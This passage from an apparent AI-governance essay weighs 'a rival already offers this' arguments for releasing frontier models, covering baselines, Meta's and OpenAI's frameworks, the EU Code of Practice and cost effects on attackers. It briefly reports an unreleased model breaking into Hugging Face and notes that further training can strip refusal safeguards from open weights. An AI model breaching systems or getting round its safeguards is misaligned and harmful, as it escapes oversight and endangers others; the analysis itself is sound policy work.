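Equal gains in score may not produce equal increases in harm. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each with the same independent chance of success, and all of them must succeed. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% in three equal gains lifts the share of completed attacks from 3% to 10%, then 27%, then 72%. The last gain raises that share by nearly twice as much as the first two combined, even though a developer could correctly report that it was no larger than the first in score.

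Requiring the developer to show that the upper end of the interval is below 3 points slows this climb, because most of the models that pass will be less than 3 points better than their predecessor. But small improvements still accumulate as long as each new release becomes the next baseline.

One remedy is to keep the baseline constant. Every developer compares its model with the one that scored 40, and the rule allows a total rise of, say, 10 points. The releases at 43, 46 and 49 pass, and the one at 52 fails.

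One objection to a fixed baseline is that it ignores which models attackers can already get. Suppose a company that doesn't follow the rule publishes a model that scores 58. The rule would still block the model that scores 52, although an attacker would have no reason to prefer it. Over the years, the baseline would become so outdated that almost every useful model would fail.

I think the two baselines answer different questions, so a developer should report both.

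The seventh developer would report that its model scores 3 points above the best one available and 21 points above the original baseline. The first figure estimates what this release adds, and the second shows the total increase across the series. A threshold at 60 would trigger a stricter review even if the latest increase was small.

Some increases in capability have been large enough to detect against a moving baseline. For example, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits on ExploitBench only weeks after GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had produced none.

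### Meta's framework

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets out when the company will develop and publish its most capable models. The second version, dated 7 April 2026, made it harder to defend a release by pointing to a rival model. The main test in the first version, from February 2025, was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which it would not do if a rival model could do the same. The main test is now whether the model would "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. A model can be a material factor even if a rival model could have given the same help.

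Meta also changed which models the framework covers. It used to cover only models that exceeded the most advanced ones. It now includes any model likely to match one that Meta has already judged able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe without safeguards. Parity with a dangerous model can therefore bring a release under the framework, whereas before it helped to exclude the release. Part of the definition of critical risk, the highest of Meta's three levels, still uses the old wording.

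The consequences of a bad result became milder at the same time. A high-risk rating used to mean "Do not release" and now means "Deploy with mitigations", provided the safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. A critical rating used to mean "Stop", but development can now continue with safeguards.

Existing models enter Meta's assessment in several ways, and the baseline is not always the same:

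- Meta chooses a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', by expected abilities, computing needs, intended uses and form of release. It tests these models and publishes the results as context.
- An outcome is in scope only if it is "net new", meaning that the stated attacker could not achieve it at that scale and cost with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. A rival AI model therefore can't take an outcome off the list.
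- In uplift studies, the control group may use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If Alder is available to the control group, a study of Birch measures only what Birch adds.

The cyber scenarios are less clear. They refer to attacks that cost much less than they would "absent Frontier AI capabilities", a phrase that can be read in two ways. Meta defines Frontier AI as a model it is developing itself, so the literal comparison is with a world that has every rival's model but not Meta's, and a tie with a rival would matter a lot. In the ordinary sense of the phrase, the comparison is with a world that has no advanced AI at all, and a tie would be irrelevant.

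General benchmarks could help Meta choose the reference class, and a strong coding score would normally lead it to test for cyber risk, but they could not determine the risk level. For cyberattacks, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges. A model stays at moderate risk or lower if, in every category, it solves fewer than 75% of the challenges within ten attempts. This threshold is fairly sensitive, because if all the challenges in a category were equally hard, a model would reach it by succeeding on only about 13% of single attempts. A model that reaches the threshold in any category is then tested on realistic attacks. One example of a high-risk result is completing a corporate-scale network attack at least once in ten tries without alerting standard defences. Kimi K3's single success on The Last Ones would not meet that condition by itself, because that range has no defences to alert.

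These thresholds do not change when a rival publishes a stronger model. Meta also commits to training a model in the dangerous subject before releasing its weights, to estimate the most an attacker could get from it. It commits to testing the reference models but does not commit to retraining them, so its comparisons may exaggerate its own model's lead, as OpenAI's did with gpt-oss.

The safeguards condition may be the hardest to meet for a high-risk model. Meta's example for biology is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on SecureBio's BioTIER test, and at least 40% of the time under every attack in a typical set. For open weights, Meta says it will also consider attackers who can train the model further. Such training would probably undo ordinary refusal training, regardless of what rivals have released.

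### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, deals with rivals in a separate clause. It applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts and meets three conditions:

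- lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could lead to that, but its wording is narrower. It concerns the level of safeguards, and it applies only if the rival's model has reached High or Critical capability in the same area and has weaker safeguards than those OpenAI has committed to.

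A tie on general benchmarks, such as science questions, doesn't show that a rival's model has reached the High threshold in biology or what safeguards it has. To meet the framework's requirement, OpenAI would need tests of the dangerous capability itself and evidence about the rival's safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI's internal safety group is also supposed to consider the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, but this too covers only models that have crossed a capability threshold.

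The third condition is particularly hard to meet with open weights. Suppose a rival has published a High-capability model whose refusals anyone can train away. If OpenAI published an equally capable model with the same weakness, its safeguards would be no more protective than the rival's against a determined attacker. OpenAI would need a more durable safeguard, such as removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. If the rival only hosts its model, even weak monitoring gives the rival some control that OpenAI would lose by publishing weights.

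The condition is meant to prevent two developers from taking turns citing each other's weaker safeguards until neither has any. Safeguards can be expensive, which gives developers a reason to weaken them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing its most capable training runs need.

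OpenAI did not need the clause for gpt-oss, which it judged to be below High. But the framework did shape the testing, because under it publishing weights can require a new assessment, and it calls for fine-tuning when weights will be public. OpenAI also regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may later do. For an open-weight release, a finding of parity can therefore become outdated as people improve one model more than the other.

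The clause may not last. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face and an upcoming model, Astra, showed signs of Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes both events. On 1 September, OpenAI still used the existing framework in *Path to Astra* to classify Astra as Critical, and linked to its April 2025 announcement.

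OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes four kinds of protection: alignment training, sandboxing, blocking harmful use, and monitoring. Only alignment training stays with a model after someone downloads it. A revised framework built around the other three would offer little guidance on open weights unless OpenAI addressed open weights separately.

### The EU Code of Practice

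Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law. The document covers cyber offence, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

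As published in July 2025, the Code's safety chapter lets a developer skip independent outside testing for a particular risk if it shows that, for that risk, its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

A model can serve as the reference only if it was on the market before the Code appeared or has gone through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risk unacceptable. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in 2026, so it could serve only if it had been through the full assessment.

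The new model then has to meet three criteria. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible error, on relevant, up-to-date and quick-to-run benchmarks for that risk. It must also have no known difference from the reference model in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

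Under the Code, a developer can rely on a comparison with a reference model only if the reference model's own risk is acceptable. Unlike an argument about availability, the comparison can't justify a release by showing that the new model is no more dangerous than one everybody can already download. It only saves the developer from repeating work.

A tie on general benchmarks would fail the second criterion, which requires tests relevant to the specific risk. But even relevant tests can understate a difference if they are quick. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro looked only modestly different on UK AISI's narrow hacking tasks, and the gap appeared larger on a long simulated attack. The third criterion would require a developer who knew of such a gap to take it into account, but a developer who had never run a long attack would have no known difference to report. The Code's comparison is therefore safest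 for a new model that is clearly weaker than the reference model, and least safe for one that only just matches it.

### Choosing the rival

A rival model supports the argument from availability only if the attacker in the stated threat scenario can get it now and use it to cause the harm described there. An announced model doesn't count until its weights have been released. A closed model counts only for what the attacker could get from it before the provider noticed. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed. An American developer defending an open-weight release may therefore have to use Chinese models as a baseline, even if its model's scores are similar to those of closed American models.

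The best baseline can change with the threat. Wallace and colleagues found gpt-oss clearly ahead of three other open-weight models of 2025 on TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's test of unpublished laboratory protocols, while GLM-5.3 was the strongest baseline for building exploits in the autumn of 2026. A developer who uses one baseline for every threat will usually pick a model that is weak on at least one of them. The baseline must also be a model the attacker can afford to run.

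Picking the rival with the highest measured score tends to overstate how capable that rival is, because the assessor is selecting for good luck as well as ability. Suppose five rivals all have a true score of 50, and each measurement has a standard error of 4 points. The highest of the five measured scores will be nearly 55 on average, so a new model with a true score of 54 would appear to add nothing. To avoid this, the assessor can use one set of runs to choose the rival and a fresh set to measure it.

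An untested model can't serve as the baseline because its dangerous-capability score is unknown, and general benchmarks can't supply that score. If Birch scores 55 on a test of exploit-building and an untested rival might score anywhere from 40 to 60, Birch's score could be anywhere from 15 points higher than the rival's to 5 points lower.

CAISI's July comparison contains no ExploitBench score for V4 Pro, so Z.ai could not have used that comparison to argue that V4 Pro already matched GLM-5.2 in exploit-building. A developer can download an untested rival and test it. If it won't, it should compare its model with the strongest rival that somebody has tested, because counting untested models would reward developers for leaving them untested. This may overstate the danger of the release, but the developer can correct the error by running the missing test.

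### What each pattern of results supports

The table assumes that the assessor has tested both models against a stated attacker and set the equivalence margins beforehand.

| Result for the new model | What "a rival already offers this" supports |
|---|---|
| Equal on general benchmarks, with no tests of dangerous capability | Nothing about added danger. The tie is a reason to choose this rival for testing. |
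| Equal on every relevant test, after modification and at similar cost | The release adds little for this attacker and this harm. Absolute risk is still a separate question. |
| Equal general scores, but better on long tasks | The claim fails for attacks that need many steps. It may still hold for other threats. |
| Equal capability, but far cheaper | The claim holds for attackers with ample money. It fails for those whose budget limits their attempts. |
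| Equal capability, but more durable safeguards | The release adds little, and less than a copy of the rival would. It does not reduce the danger from the rival. |

Even the second row needs a check that the two models succeed at the same tasks, since an attacker can use both.

The fourth row can matter more than it seems to. Suppose two models each complete an intrusion once in 1,000 runs, a failed run costs only the tokens, and the extortionists have $5,000. At $46 a run, the price UK AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, they can afford 108 runs and have about a 10% chance of at least one success. At V4 Pro's $1.19, they can afford about 4,200 runs and have a 98% chance. A state agency that could pay for 4,200 runs at either price would save money with the cheaper model but gain no extra successes.

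If the safeguards are more durable, their benefit depends on what people would otherwise use. Attackers who can still download the permissive rival will do so. But if the new model replaces the rival in ordinary use, fewer people will have at hand a model that readily helps with a harmful request. A developer would also need durable safeguards to meet OpenAI's condition of being more protective than the rival.

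When the claim fails for one threat, the developer has options besides withholding the model. It can host the model and monitor its use, publish a smaller version, or remove the dangerous skill and retest it. Meta says that for models with strong cyber abilities it will consider giving defenders access first, including major software providers and widely used open-source projects. Early access suits the third row well, since it lets defenders fix some of the flaws that a more reliable attacker would exploit. It would help much less against a biological threat, where the defence may be a vaccine that takes months to make.
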